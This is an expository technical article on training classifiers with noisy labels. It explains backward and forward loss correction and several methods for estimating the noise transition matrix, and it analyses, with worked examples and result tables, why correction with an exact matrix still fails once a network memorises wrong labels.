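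## Correcting the loss with known or estimated noise rates

Loss correction builds the noise matrix T into the training loss so that a network trained on noisy labels learns the clean class probabilities. Backward correction adjusts the losses with the inverse of T. Forward correction passes the network's predictions through T before comparing them with the labels. Patrini and colleagues named both methods and gave them a general form for any number of classes.

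In an example with three classes and 20% symmetric noise, T has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.1 everywhere else. For a picture that certainly belongs to class 1, the network predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

### Backward correction

Cross-entropy gives a loss for every label the picture might carry. Written as a vector ℓ with entries −log p_j, the losses in the example are (0.105, 2.996, 2.996). Backward correction replaces this vector with

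ℓ← = T⁻¹ ℓ

and charges the network the entry that belongs to the recorded label. Averaged over the labels that an example of true class i may carry, the corrected loss is

Σⱼ T(i, j) ℓ←ⱼ = (T T⁻¹ ℓ)ᵢ = ℓᵢ

This is the ordinary loss on the clean label, so the corrected loss is unbiased. The equation holds for every prediction and every true class, and requires only that T be invertible.

In the example, the inverse has about 1.286 on the diagonal and −0.143 elsewhere. A label of class 1 gives a corrected loss of 1.286 × 0.105 − 0.143 × (2.996 + 2.996), or about −0.72. A label of class 2 or 3 gives about 3.41. Weighted by the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, these losses average 0.105, the loss on the correct label. Without the correction, the average loss would be 0.68.

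Natarajan and colleagues had published the two-class version in 2013. If a is the rate at which class 1 becomes 0 and b the rate at which class 0 becomes 1, the corrected loss for a recorded label of 1 is

[(1 − b) · loss for label 1 − a · loss for label 0] / (1 − a − b)

The division makes the loss steeper, and the main sampling term in the error bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − a − b). If 40% of the labels in each class are wrong, that term is five times as large as with clean labels. The correction keeps the logistic loss convex but makes the hinge loss non-convex, so a search for the minimum of the corrected hinge loss may get stuck.

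In their experiments, Natarajan and colleagues chose the two noise rates by cross-validation, trying different values and comparing the results on held-out data. This is impractical with many classes, because a thousand classes can have about a million separate rates to choose.

### Forward correction

Forward correction leaves the losses alone and asks what the network's prediction implies about the noisy label. If p is the prediction for the true class, the implied probabilities of the recorded labels are Tᵀp, where Tᵀ is the transpose of T. The loss for a recorded label j is

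−log Σᵢ T(i, j) pᵢ

In the example, Tᵀp is (0.73, 0.135, 0.135). The loss for a label of class 2 is therefore −log 0.135, about 2.0, compared with 3.0 under ordinary cross-entropy.

| Recorded label | Cross-entropy | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.11 | −0.72 | 0.31 |
| Class 2 or 3 | 3.00 | 3.41 | 2.00 |
| Average over the noise | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

Forward correction does not give an unbiased estimate of the clean loss. In the example, the average forward loss is 0.65, while the clean loss is 0.11. The method guarantees only which prediction minimizes the average loss. Average cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals the noisy class probabilities, which are Tᵀ times the clean ones. Forward correction applies cross-entropy to Tᵀp, so if T has an inverse, the average loss is smallest when p equals the clean class probabilities. In the example, it falls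 from 0.652 to 0.639 as p moves from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to the correct (1, 0, 0). Uncorrected cross-entropy would be smallest at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

Patrini and colleagues proved this for a family of losses, including cross-entropy and squared error, that are smallest at the true probabilities. The network must also be flexible enough to represent the clean class probabilities. With a simpler model, minimizing the forward loss may give a different approximation from the one that training on clean labels would give. The average backward loss avoids this problem because it ranks all models exactly as the clean loss does.

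The idea behind forward correction came from Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues (2014), in *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels*. They placed a "noise layer" after the softmax, with the noise matrix as its weights, and removed it when testing on clean data. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) traces the approach to Mnih and Hinton, who learned a noise layer for two-class problems in 2012, and notes that Goldberger and Ben-Reuven later added a version for instance-dependent noise.

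### Why the backward loss has no lower limit

The backward loss for a label of class 1 contains the term +0.143 × (log p₂ + log p₃), which falls without limit as p₂ and p₃ approach zero. In the example the loss is −0.72. If the network lowers p₂ and p₃ to 0.001 each, the loss falls to −1.97, and at one in a million each it is −3.95.

The same problem appears in the gradient. Backward correction replaces the usual target, 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the rest, with a row of T⁻¹, here (1.286, −0.143, −0.143). Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so the network can never reach this target, and the gradient keeps pushing its outputs toward it. Label smoothing changes the target in the opposite direction, lowering the 1 and raising the 0s.

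A network that memorises the single label of each training picture can drive its total corrected loss towards minus infinity. The unbiasedness of the corrected loss prevents this only when the network sees many noisy labels for similar inputs, because the wrong labels then produce large positive losses.

In the example, each implied probability is a weighted average of the entries in one column of T, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and the forward loss on any label is between 0.22 and 2.30. If T contains zeros, the loss has no upper limit, but it still can't fall below zero.

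Forward correction also weakens labels that contradict a confident prediction. Its gradient pulls towards the probability of each true class given both the prediction and the recorded label:

target for class k = T(k, j) pₖ / Σᵢ T(i, j) pᵢ

For a label of class 2 in the example, the target is about (0.67, 0.30, 0.04), so the label lowers the score of class 1 with a gradient of 0.23, compared with 0.9 under ordinary cross-entropy. At a prediction of (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), the gradient is only 0.03. The network can still memorise wrong labels, so even an exact T does not guarantee a good classifier.

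### Estimating the matrix from anchor points

The usual way to estimate T from noisy labels is to use anchor points, which are examples that belong to one class with certainty. Because an anchor point of class i has a clean probability of 1 for that class, its noisy class probabilities equal row i of T. In the three-class example, an anchor point of class 1 has noisy class probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

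Patrini and colleagues turned this into a procedure:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels with ordinary cross-entropy.
2. For each class i, find the example to which the network gives the highest probability of being labelled i.
3. Copy the network's full prediction for that example into row i of T.
4. Train again with the corrected loss.

The second and third steps use no labels, so they can be run on any unlabelled examples from the same source. For most data sets, the example at the 97th percentile replaced the highest-scoring one, to avoid depending on an extreme prediction.

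The method assumes that every class has an anchor point and that the first network has learned the noisy class probabilities accurately. If the clearest picture of class 1 has clean probabilities of only (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the procedure records (0.73, 0.135, 0.135) as the first row of T and overstates the noise. If the network is overconfident, the procedure understates the noise. For example, a network that has begun to memorise labels may give a probability of 0.98 to the label of its most confident picture, which puts the estimated noise rate for that class at only 2%. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) argues that overconfidence is inevitable in such two-step methods, because a network trained without T tends to output more extreme probabilities than the noise allows.

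Patrini and colleagues found that small errors in T usually had only a mild effect, but they can change the prediction for ambiguous inputs. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives a five-class example. With the true T, the clean probabilities are 0.30 for class 4 and 0.25 for class 3. Changing two entries of T, a total error of 2%, makes them 0.26 and 0.28, so the predicted class changes from 4 to 3.

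### Results with known and estimated matrices

Patrini and colleagues tested the corrections on images and on IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative. They corrupted the training labels by a known rule and held out 10% of the training data for validation. They averaged five runs on MNIST and IMDB but ran the larger CIFAR networks only once, so differences of a point or two on CIFAR mean little.

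Their asymmetric noise rate applies only to the affected classes. The CIFAR-10 recipe corrupts five of the ten classes, so a rate of 60% makes 30% of all labels wrong. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five related classes, and the recipe changes labels from each class to the next in its group, and from the last class to the first. This affects every class, so a rate of 60% makes 60% of all labels wrong. On IMDB, the noise rate in one direction varies while the rate in the other stays at 5%. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

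| Data and noise | Cross-entropy | Backward, known T | Forward, known T | Backward, estimated T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, asymmetric 60% | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 67.4 | 64.9 |
| IMDB, word embedding, asymmetric 40% | 58.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 77.0 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers, symmetric 20% | 83.7 | 81.5 | 85.6 | 80.4 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers, asymmetric 20% | 85.0 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 87.0 |
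| CIFAR-10, 14 layers, asymmetric 60% | 57.6 | 75.2 | 84.5 | 66.7 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 44 layers, asymmetric 20% | 63.5 | 53.8 | 68.1 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 44 layers, asymmetric 60% | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 18.5 | 15.9 |

When T was known, forward correction recovered most of the lost accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network scored 87.8% without added noise and 84.5% with 60% asymmetric noise. The CIFAR-100 network scored 68.5% without added noise and almost the same with 60% noise. Ordinary cross-entropy fails at this rate because the most common label in each affected class is wrong. On CIFAR-10, a network that learned the noisy class probabilities perfectly would misclassify all the unambiguous pictures in five classes and score about 50%.

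Backward correction helped under heavy noise but did harm under mild noise. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, it was 2.2 points worse than no correction when the noise was symmetric and 1.2 points worse when it was asymmetric. With a 32-layer network, the gaps were 3.6 and 4.6 points. On CIFAR-100 with 20% asymmetric noise, backward correction scored 53.8% with the exact matrix, almost ten points below plain cross-entropy, and 63.8% with the estimated matrix. The estimated matrix may have done better because the first network was overconfident, which would bring the matrix closer to the identity and weaken the correction.

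Patrini and colleagues think forward correction does better because it is easier to optimise, since in theory both methods reach the best classifier with unlimited data. Backward correction inverts T, which can give coefficients that differ by orders of magnitude. To reduce this problem, they suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming less noise. They also suspect that backward correction drastically changes the curvature of the loss, but it changes only terms that are linear in the class scores, so the curvature with respect to those scores stays the same.

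On CIFAR-100 at 60% noise, forward correction reached 68.4% accuracy with the true matrix but only 15.9% with the estimated one, slightly below no correction. Patrini and colleagues blame heavy noise combined with only 500 pictures per class. But at this noise rate, the anchor-point method would fail even with unlimited data. Suppose 60% of dolphins are labelled "otter", 60% of otters are labelled as the next class, and the rest are labelled correctly. The picture most likely to be labelled "otter" is then a dolphin. The method therefore copies the dolphins' row of T into the otters' row, and the corrected network learns to call dolphins otters. The same shift happens in every class.

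The method requires each label to be more common in its own class than in any other, so the largest entry in each column of T must be on the diagonal. On CIFAR-10, swapping cat and dog labels at 60% noise violates this condition. Confusing those two classes is enough to explain the fall in accuracy from 84.5% to 74.8%.

### When noisy labels cannot identify the matrix

Without an assumption about the clean labels, even unlimited noisy data do not determine T. Suppose pictures of a certain kind have noisy class probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). They may all belong to class 1, with one label in five wrong, or all the labels may be right, with one picture in five belonging to another class. Both explanations predict the same noisy labels. More generally, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* that if T is the product of two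 matrices, one of them can describe the noise while the other becomes part of the clean class probabilities.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to learn the noise layer together with the network. The network could learn the noise itself and leave the layer at the identity, and infinitely many other combinations fitted equally well. They addressed this by favoring noisier matrices. They proved that, under strong assumptions, the true matrix has the smallest diagonal sum of any that fit. In the three-class example, that sum is 2.4, compared with 3 for the identity.

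In practice, Sukhbaatar and colleagues used weight decay, which has a similar effect. On a data set of house numbers from street photographs, they held the noise layer at the identity for five epochs and then trained it for 95. The ordinary network tolerated up to 30% noise, while the one with the noise layer tolerated up to 70% and did as well as a network given the true matrix. But too much weight decay makes the estimated matrix noisier than the true one, and there is no direct way to tune the decay without clean data.

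Instance-dependent noise is harder still, because if each input can have its own matrix T, almost any clean probabilities are consistent with the observed labels for some choice of matrices. Most estimators therefore assume the same T for every input.

Some noise matrices are useless even when known exactly. Sukhbaatar and colleagues considered pictures that belong to none of the classes but carry one of their labels at random. Treating these pictures as an extra class gives a matrix with no inverse, because a picture of no class and a picture equally likely to belong to each class have the same distribution of labels. Adding some pictures labelled as belonging to no class makes the matrix invertible.

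Extra labels can also help identify the noise rates. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) studies data where each example may have several labels, and uses the correlations between noisy labels to identify the noise for each class.

### Using a trusted subset

A small set of clean labels removes much of the ambiguity in estimating T. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) use such a set in a method they call gold loss correction. They first train a network on the noisy labels. For each true class i, they then average the network's predictions over the trusted examples of that class and use the average as row i of T. Finally, they train a new network with forward correction on the noisy data and ordinary cross-entropy on the trusted data.

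The trusted label identifies each example's row of T, so this method doesn't need the largest entry in each column to be on the diagonal. It does assume that the true class gives no further information about the noisy label once the input is known. This holds when the input determines the class. When inputs are ambiguous, the average mixes several rows of T and makes the noise look worse than it is.

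Hendrycks and colleagues compared methods by the area under the error curve, which is roughly the average test error, over eleven noise settings from 0 to 100%. On CIFAR-10, they treated the labels of 5% of the training set (2,500 pictures) as trusted. When the noise moved labels from each class to one other class, the error was 53.3% without correction, 38.6% for forward correction with anchor points, and 6.6% for gold loss correction. Training only on the trusted pictures gave 39.6%. Adding the trusted labels to the anchor-point method without improving its estimate of T gave 47.8%, so most of the benefit of gold loss correction came from its better estimate.

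The comparison favours trusted data because many of the settings exceed 50% noise, where anchor points can give the wrong row of the noise matrix. When the wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes, the anchor-point method had an error of 9.1% and gold loss correction 9.0%, so the clean labels hardly helped. Correcting with a poor matrix can also give worse results than not correcting at all. On a small data set for tagging parts of speech in tweets, with evenly spread noise and 5% trusted data, forward correction with anchor points had an error of 51.7%, compared with 37.1% without correction and 31.0% with gold loss correction.

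Counting the first network's predicted classes on the trusted examples is a simpler way to fill in the matrix, but it discards the network's uncertainty. A network may predict the right class almost every time even when 40% of the labels are wrong, and the counts then show hardly any noise. Counting gave an error of 22.4% for evenly spread noise on CIFAR-10.

### Estimating the matrix without anchor points

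Several later methods try to improve the estimate without clean labels. They differ in how much they still depend on anchor points, and their accuracy figures are comparable only within a study. For CIFAR-10 with 45% of each class relabelled as one other class, one study reports 54.7% accuracy for forward correction with an estimated matrix and another reports 77.4%. The figures differ because the studies trained their networks differently.

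**T-revision.** *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* starts with the anchor-point estimate and adds an adjustable correction ΔT, which is trained together with the classifier. The loss multiplies cross-entropy for the recorded class y by p_y/(Tᵀp)_y. In the three-class example, a label of class 1 gets a weight of 1.23 and a label of class 2 a weight of 0.37. With the true T, the average of this loss approaches the clean loss as the dataset grows, and the method relies on the assumption that a more accurate matrix will lower this average. There is no proof that training will find the true matrix.

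To test the method without good anchor points, the study removed the 20% of CIFAR-10 images in each class that a network classified most confidently. At 50% symmetric noise, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 74.3% with forward correction and from 83.4% to 81.6% with T-revision. The loss of anchor points cannot fully explain these drops, because accuracy also fell from 72.8% to 70.4% with a method that uses no transition matrix.

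*Dual T* (2020) writes T as the product of two matrices, using the class predicted by the first network as an intermediate step. The first matrix comes from the network's predictions at the anchor points, as before. The second comes from counting how often examples with each predicted class carry each recorded label. Counting is easier than estimating probabilities, and it can correct for the network's overconfidence. Suppose the network in the three-class example gives (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) at the anchor point of class 1, but usually predicts the true class. The counts then give about 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, and the product has a first row of (0.786, 0.107, 0.107), close to the true values.

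The method assumes that once the predicted class is known, the true class gives no further information about the recorded label. The proof that its error is smaller also assumes that estimating the noisy class probabilities introduces at least as much error as the counting and label-fitting steps combined. If the network's probabilities are already right, the method counts the noise twice. In the example, it would multiply T by itself and put 0.66 on the diagonal instead of 0.8.

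The Dual T estimate raised the accuracy of forward correction on CIFAR-10 from 65.3% to 69.9% at 50% symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100 with a small training set, its matrix could be worse than the anchor-point estimate because there were too few images per class for reliable counts.

Li and colleagues use **volume minimisation** to estimate T from a geometric condition instead of anchor points. With three classes, every set of class probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. T maps this triangle to a smaller one whose corners are the rows of T, and all noisy class probabilities lie inside it. Many triangles could enclose the same points, including the original one, which corresponds to no noise, and the method chooses the smallest. It does this by training the network and T together on the forward loss plus a small multiple of log det T, since det T measures the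 triangle's size. In the example, det T is 0.49, compared with 1 for no noise.

This finds the true T, given unlimited data, if the clean class probabilities are "sufficiently scattered". For three classes, the main requirement is that the region spanned by the examples contains the circle inscribed in the original triangle. The circle touches each side where two classes have a probability of 0.5 and the third has 0. So no example has to belong to one class with certainty, but for each class there must be some examples that certainly don't belong to it. With two classes, an example that certainly doesn't belong to one must belong to the other, so the condition still requires anchor points.

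Li and colleagues also require the correct entry of T to be the largest for each true class. When 45% of each class's labels were switched to one other class, volume minimisation scored 88.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.9% for T-revision, 77.4% for forward correction and 76.5% for Dual T. Under 50% symmetric noise, its lead over Dual T was less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues consider the estimate of the noisy class probabilities the method's main weakness.

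**Selective classification.** In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) estimate each row of T from a group of examples, instead of estimating those probabilities at single examples. For each class, they train a classifier on half the data to recognise examples with that recorded label. From the other half, they select a group of at least a minimum size in which that label is as common as possible. The share of each recorded label in the group gives one row of T.

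Averaging over a group makes the estimate more stable. The worst-case error in estimating probabilities at a single point shrinks more slowly when there are more input features. It shrinks as n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly the probabilities vary. With α = 1 and ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. The sampling error of a group average shrinks as 1/√n when the group is a fixed share of the data, so halving it takes four times as much.

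The group still has to consist almost entirely of one class, which is a looser form of the anchor-point assumption. Any examples from other classes leave an error that more data won't remove unless the data also make it possible to select a purer group. The bound multiplies this error by 2 divided by the gap between the diagonal entry of T and the next largest entry in its column. This factor is about 2.9 in the three-class example, and it grows without limit as the gap approaches zero, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

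On MNIST and a data set of letters, the error of the new estimates kept falling as the number of examples grew, while that of the anchor-point method levelled off. De Juan and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly to many classes, because each class needs its own classifiers, and that it may do badly on rare classes, where a large enough pure group is hard to find.

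## Why loss correction can fail when the noise rates are known exactly

In March 2026, Feng and colleagues reported that a network trained with the exact noise matrix T does not keep the accuracy that theory predicts. Their result implies that poor estimates of T, which researchers have usually blamed for the disappointing results of loss correction, are not the whole explanation. Patrini and colleagues called the quality of the estimate "a key factor", and *Tackling Noisy Labels with Network Parameter Additive Decomposition* (2024) gives it "a decisive role".

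### Training with the exact matrix

Feng and colleagues corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 themselves, so they knew T exactly and used it in forward correction. They trained an 18-layer network for 800 epochs instead of their usual 120, without the extra techniques that often accompany such methods. Early in training, the corrected network was more accurate on clean test data than one trained with ordinary cross-entropy, especially on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy then fell, and it ended no better than the uncorrected network.

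In *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning*, Bae, Shin and colleagues (2024) found that a network trained with the exact transition matrix still memorised wrong labels on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. At 50% noise, accuracy was 46.6% with plain training, 57.4% with forward correction using the exact matrix, and 71.8% with forward correction using a Dual T estimate. The less accurate matrix gave a better classifier, possibly because Dual T can overstate the noise, which further weakens the influence of wrong labels. When Bae and colleagues used the exact matrix to resample the training examples instead of correcting the loss, accuracy was 66.8%, so the way a method uses the matrix also matters.

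### The target with unlimited data

With unlimited data and a flexible network, forward correction learns the clean class probabilities, while plain training learns the noisy ones. Feng and colleagues calculate the resulting difference in accuracy. Let δ be the probability that an input does not belong to its most likely class, which is 0.3 for a picture with a 70% chance of showing a cat. The corrected classifier is right with probability 1 − δ, the best possible. Plain training is equally accurate wherever noise leaves the most probable class unchanged. Where noise changes it, correction raises accuracy by at least 1 − 2δ if δ is below 0.5. In the earlier two-class example, where 30% of class 1 became class 0, the gain is 0.4 for an input whose clean probability of class 1 is 0.7.

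Feng and colleagues attribute forward correction's early lead to this gain, and its larger lead on CIFAR-100 to that dataset's more ambiguous images. That explanation does not work for symmetric noise, which never changes the most probable class below the tipping point. With unlimited data, correction would therefore improve calibration but not accuracy. The forward gradient, described below, is a better explanation.

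Limited data can make forward correction inaccurate even before the network memorises anything. The network's estimate of the noisy class probabilities always contains some error, and Bae and colleagues point out that forward correction passes this error through the inverse of T. Symmetric noise shrinks the differences between class probabilities, and undoing the shrinkage enlarges the errors by the same factor. With ten classes, the factor is about 1.3 at 20% noise and 9 at 80% noise, so an error of 0.02 becomes 0.18 at the higher rate.

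### The target of a network that memorises

For the end of training, Feng and colleagues use the earlier model, in which every input occurs once with a single noisy label and the network fits each label as closely as the loss allows. The network's prediction for each input can then vary independently of the others. For a recorded label j, the forward loss is minus the logarithm of the average of the entries in column j of T, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The average is largest, and the loss smallest, when the network puts all its probability on the class with the largest entry in that column, which is the class most likely to be recorded as j.

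In the three-class example with 20% symmetric noise, T has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. Suppose a picture of class 1 is labelled class 2. Column 2 of T is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so the loss is 2.30 if the network is certain of class 1 and 0.22 if it has memorised the label and is certain of class 2. Over the whole training set, a network that always gives the true class has an average loss of 0.64, compared with 0.22 for one that repeats every recorded label, including the wrong ones.

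Bae and colleagues had proved the same result for any matrix T in which the largest entry of every column is on the diagonal. When T meets that condition, a network that has memorised its training labels makes the same predictions on the training set whether T is exact, roughly estimated or not used.

With other matrices, the memorised answer can differ from the recorded label. Feng and colleagues give this example:

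| True class | Recorded as bird | Recorded as dog | Recorded as cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Each class receives its correct label more often than any wrong one, but a bird is more likely than a dog to be labelled "dog", and a dog is slightly more likely than a cat to be labelled "cat". A memorising network with forward correction therefore predicts "bird" for every picture labelled "dog" and "dog" for every picture labelled "cat", and it never predicts "cat". If the classes are equally common and every picture is unambiguous, it correctly classifies 95% of the birds, 35% of the dogs and none of the cats. Its overall accuracy is 43%, compared with 41% for a network that repeats the labels.

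Feng and colleagues call this a fragile trade-off between repairing errors and spoiling correct labels. But when classes are equally common and unambiguous, the correction never lowers overall accuracy, because the largest entries of the columns add up to at least as much as the diagonal. Feng and colleagues also argue that training may get stuck before it reaches these answers, because the gradient almost vanishes whenever the network is nearly certain of any class. The network might then stay at the recorded label even where another answer has a lower loss. They support this with a map of the gradient for three classes, not with measurements on trained networks.

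A memorising network is certain of every answer, so its calibration error equals its error rate.

### Best-epoch and final accuracy

The theorem assumes that the network has seen every input during training, but test pictures are new. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that networks that fit wrong labels make the same errors on new pictures at about the same rate. When 30% of the dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set were labeled "cat", a network that fitted all the labels classified roughly 30% of the test dogs as cats, and the other classes were unaffected. If the same holds for symmetric noise, final test accuracy should be close to the share of correct training labels.

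Published results allow a rough check if the right figures are used. In their main results table, Feng and colleagues list 86.8% accuracy for both plain training and forward correction on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. At 80% noise, they list 62.9% for plain training and 63.3% for forward correction. These figures match the baselines in *DivideMix* (2020), a paper on relabelling doubtful examples, for the best accuracy in any epoch. *DivideMix* also reports the average over the last ten epochs. The figures do not come from Feng and colleagues' test with the exact matrix.

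The forward correction figures come originally from *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019), which estimated T at epoch 75 of 300. In that study, plain training, forward correction and a third method, which started at epoch 105, have identical best accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 20%, 50% and 80% noise. Accuracy most likely peaked before either correction began, so the best accuracies for all three methods describe an uncorrected network and don't show whether correction helps.

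The final test accuracies are more useful, and the table gives them in per cent, as listed in *DivideMix*. That paper's noise rates also count labels redrawn as the true class, so the second column converts them to the share of labels that are correct.

| Labels redrawn | Labels still correct | Plain, best epoch | Plain, final | Forward, best epoch | Forward, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 86.8 | 82.7 | 86.8 | 83.1 |
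| 50% | 55% | 79.4 | 57.9 | 79.8 | 59.4 |
| 80% | 28% | 62.9 | 26.1 | 63.3 | 26.2 |
| 90% | 19% | 42.7 | 16.8 | 42.9 | 18.8 |

Both methods reach a final accuracy within five percentage points of the share of correct labels, as the theorem suggests. Forward correction used an estimated matrix here, but under symmetric noise the network should memorise the same answers with even a rough estimate as with the exact matrix.

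### Why the forward gradient only delays memorisation

The early lead and the later collapse both follow from the gradient. As explained earlier, forward correction replaces the usual target of 1 for the recorded class with softer targets that depend on the network's own prediction. In the three-class example, a label of class 2 raises the score of class 2 in proportion to 1 − p₂ under plain training. Under forward correction, the pull is

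0.7 p₂ (1 − p₂) / (0.1 + 0.7 p₂)

| Probability given to the recorded class | Pull, plain training | Pull, forward correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Under forward correction, a wrong label has little effect while the network confidently predicts the true class. Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on each of 1,000 pictures of class 1, of which 200 have wrong labels. Under plain training, the wrong labels together push the score of class 1 down about 25 times as strongly as the correct ones push it up, as calculated earlier. Under forward correction, the correct labels push the score up by a total of about 7.0 and the wrong ones push it down by about 6.7, so the net effect is still a small push upward. This explains how forward correction can reach a higher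 peak even under symmetric noise.

Forward correction softens the pull of a wrong label, but the pull stays above zero at every probability between 0 and 1. A network that can adjust its prediction for one picture without changing the rest will therefore keep moving its prediction for a mislabelled picture towards the wrong label. The movement is slow at first and then speeds up, because the pull grows until the wrong class has a probability of about 0.26. Feng and colleagues therefore call the softening an illusion. Early-learning regularisation, by contrast, can cancel the pull completely.

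### What changes with several labels per picture

The collapse depends heavily on each input having only one label. Suppose a picture in the three-class example has ten labels, eight of class 1 and one of each other class. No single prediction can match all ten, and the forward loss is again smallest at the correct answer, (1, 0, 0).

Feng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by increasing the number of labels per picture from one to ten. They compared forward correction, using the exact matrix, with ideal selection, which identifies every clean label. As the number of labels increased, the accuracy of forward correction rose steadily towards that of ideal selection, and its calibration error was markedly lower.

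*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) likewise concludes that the success of loss correction depends on how often an input occurs in the training data. Loss correction very probably gives a smaller error than memorising the noisy labels when an input is frequent, but it fails with substantial probability when the input is rare. Most photographs occur only once in a data set but resemble many others, so real data probably lie between these cases.

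Feng and colleagues also measure how much a single label reveals about an input's class probabilities. They fix the input and consider several hypotheses about those probabilities. They define the information in a label as the amount by which it reduces, on average, uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. A noisy label depends on the hypothesis only through the clean label, so it cannot carry more information than the clean label and usually carries less.

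Suppose there are ten equally likely hypotheses, each assigning the picture to a different class with certainty. A clean label identifies the right hypothesis, so it carries 3.32 bits. With symmetric noise, a label carries about 1.97 bits if 20% of labels are wrong, and only 0.06 bits if 80% are wrong. This loss of information affects every method that learns from noisy labels, so it explains why such data are harder to learn from, but not why forward correction in particular ends up no better than plain training.

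### Pretrained features and mixup

The theorem identifies the lowest point of the training loss under its assumptions. It does not prove that every network reaches that point, and it does not rule out better results from stopping early or limiting what the network can memorise. Feng and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the network away from that point. Both start with an image encoder pretrained without labels and combine forward correction with mixup, which trains on blends of pictures.

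Mixup takes two training pictures, averages their pixels with weights λ and 1 − λ, and combines the losses for their two labels with the same weights. The weights and the partner change each time, so the network never trains on a mislabelled picture alone with its wrong label. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* argues that this helps the network learn patterns shared by many pictures and makes random errors harder to fit. Mixup is less effective under heavy noise, because both labels in a blend are then often wrong. It also slows memorisation without preventing it. In the same study, accuracy with mixup on CIFAR-10 fell from a best of 95.6% to a final 92.3% at 20% noise, and from 71.6% to 46.7% at 80%.

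In one version, Feng and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its features. In the other, they trained the encoder and the classifier together. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with best-epoch figures for plain training and mixup alone.

| Data and noise | Plain | Mixup alone | Frozen features, mixup and correction | Joint training, mixup and correction |
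|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 86.8 | 95.6 | 88.1 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 79.4 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 62.9 | 71.6 | 85.6 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 90% | 42.7 | 52.2 | 82.5 | 68.5 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 85.0 | – | 80.2 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 62.0 | 67.8 | 60.5 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 90% | 10.1 | 14.6 | 44.1 | 16.2 |

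The 90% rate must include labels redrawn as the true class. If 90% of the labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly over the other nine classes, an example would be as likely to carry any wrong label as the right one, and 82.5% accuracy would be impossible.

Frozen features worked best under heavy noise. A linear classifier on these features has too few weights to memorise many labels, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than six points between 20% and 90% noise. But it cannot adapt the features to the task, which limits its accuracy when most labels are correct. It did worse than plain training on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise and on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise. Joint training did much better in those two settings, but it allowed memorisation again, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 90% noise was only 16.2%.

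The results do not show how much of the benefit comes from the correction. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, mixup alone matched joint training exactly. At higher rates joint training did better, but it also had the pretrained encoder, so pretraining could account for the difference. Feng and colleagues provide clearer evidence for the correction. Using linear classifiers on pretrained features, they found that forward correction improved accuracy over plain training, mainly under heavy noise, and improved calibration more consistently.

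### Why earlier experiments found large gains

With the exact matrix, Patrini and colleagues gained 27 points on CIFAR-10 and 51 on CIFAR-100, both at 60% asymmetric noise. Correction can help much more at that rate because the most common label in each affected class is wrong. Feng and colleagues exclude such noise by assuming that the correct label in every class is more common than any single wrong one. With 20% symmetric noise, which meets this assumption, Patrini and colleagues gained only 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 in a single run of the 14-layer network.

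Their networks had probably not memorised all the labels either. At 60% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, a network that had memorised every label and used forward correction would correctly classify all the pictures in the five unaffected classes, 40% of trucks, birds and deer, and 60% of cats and dogs. Its overall accuracy would be 74% if the pictures are unambiguous, but the trained network scored 84.5%. That network had 14 layers and trained for 120 epochs, compared with 18 layers and 800 epochs in the test by Feng and colleagues.

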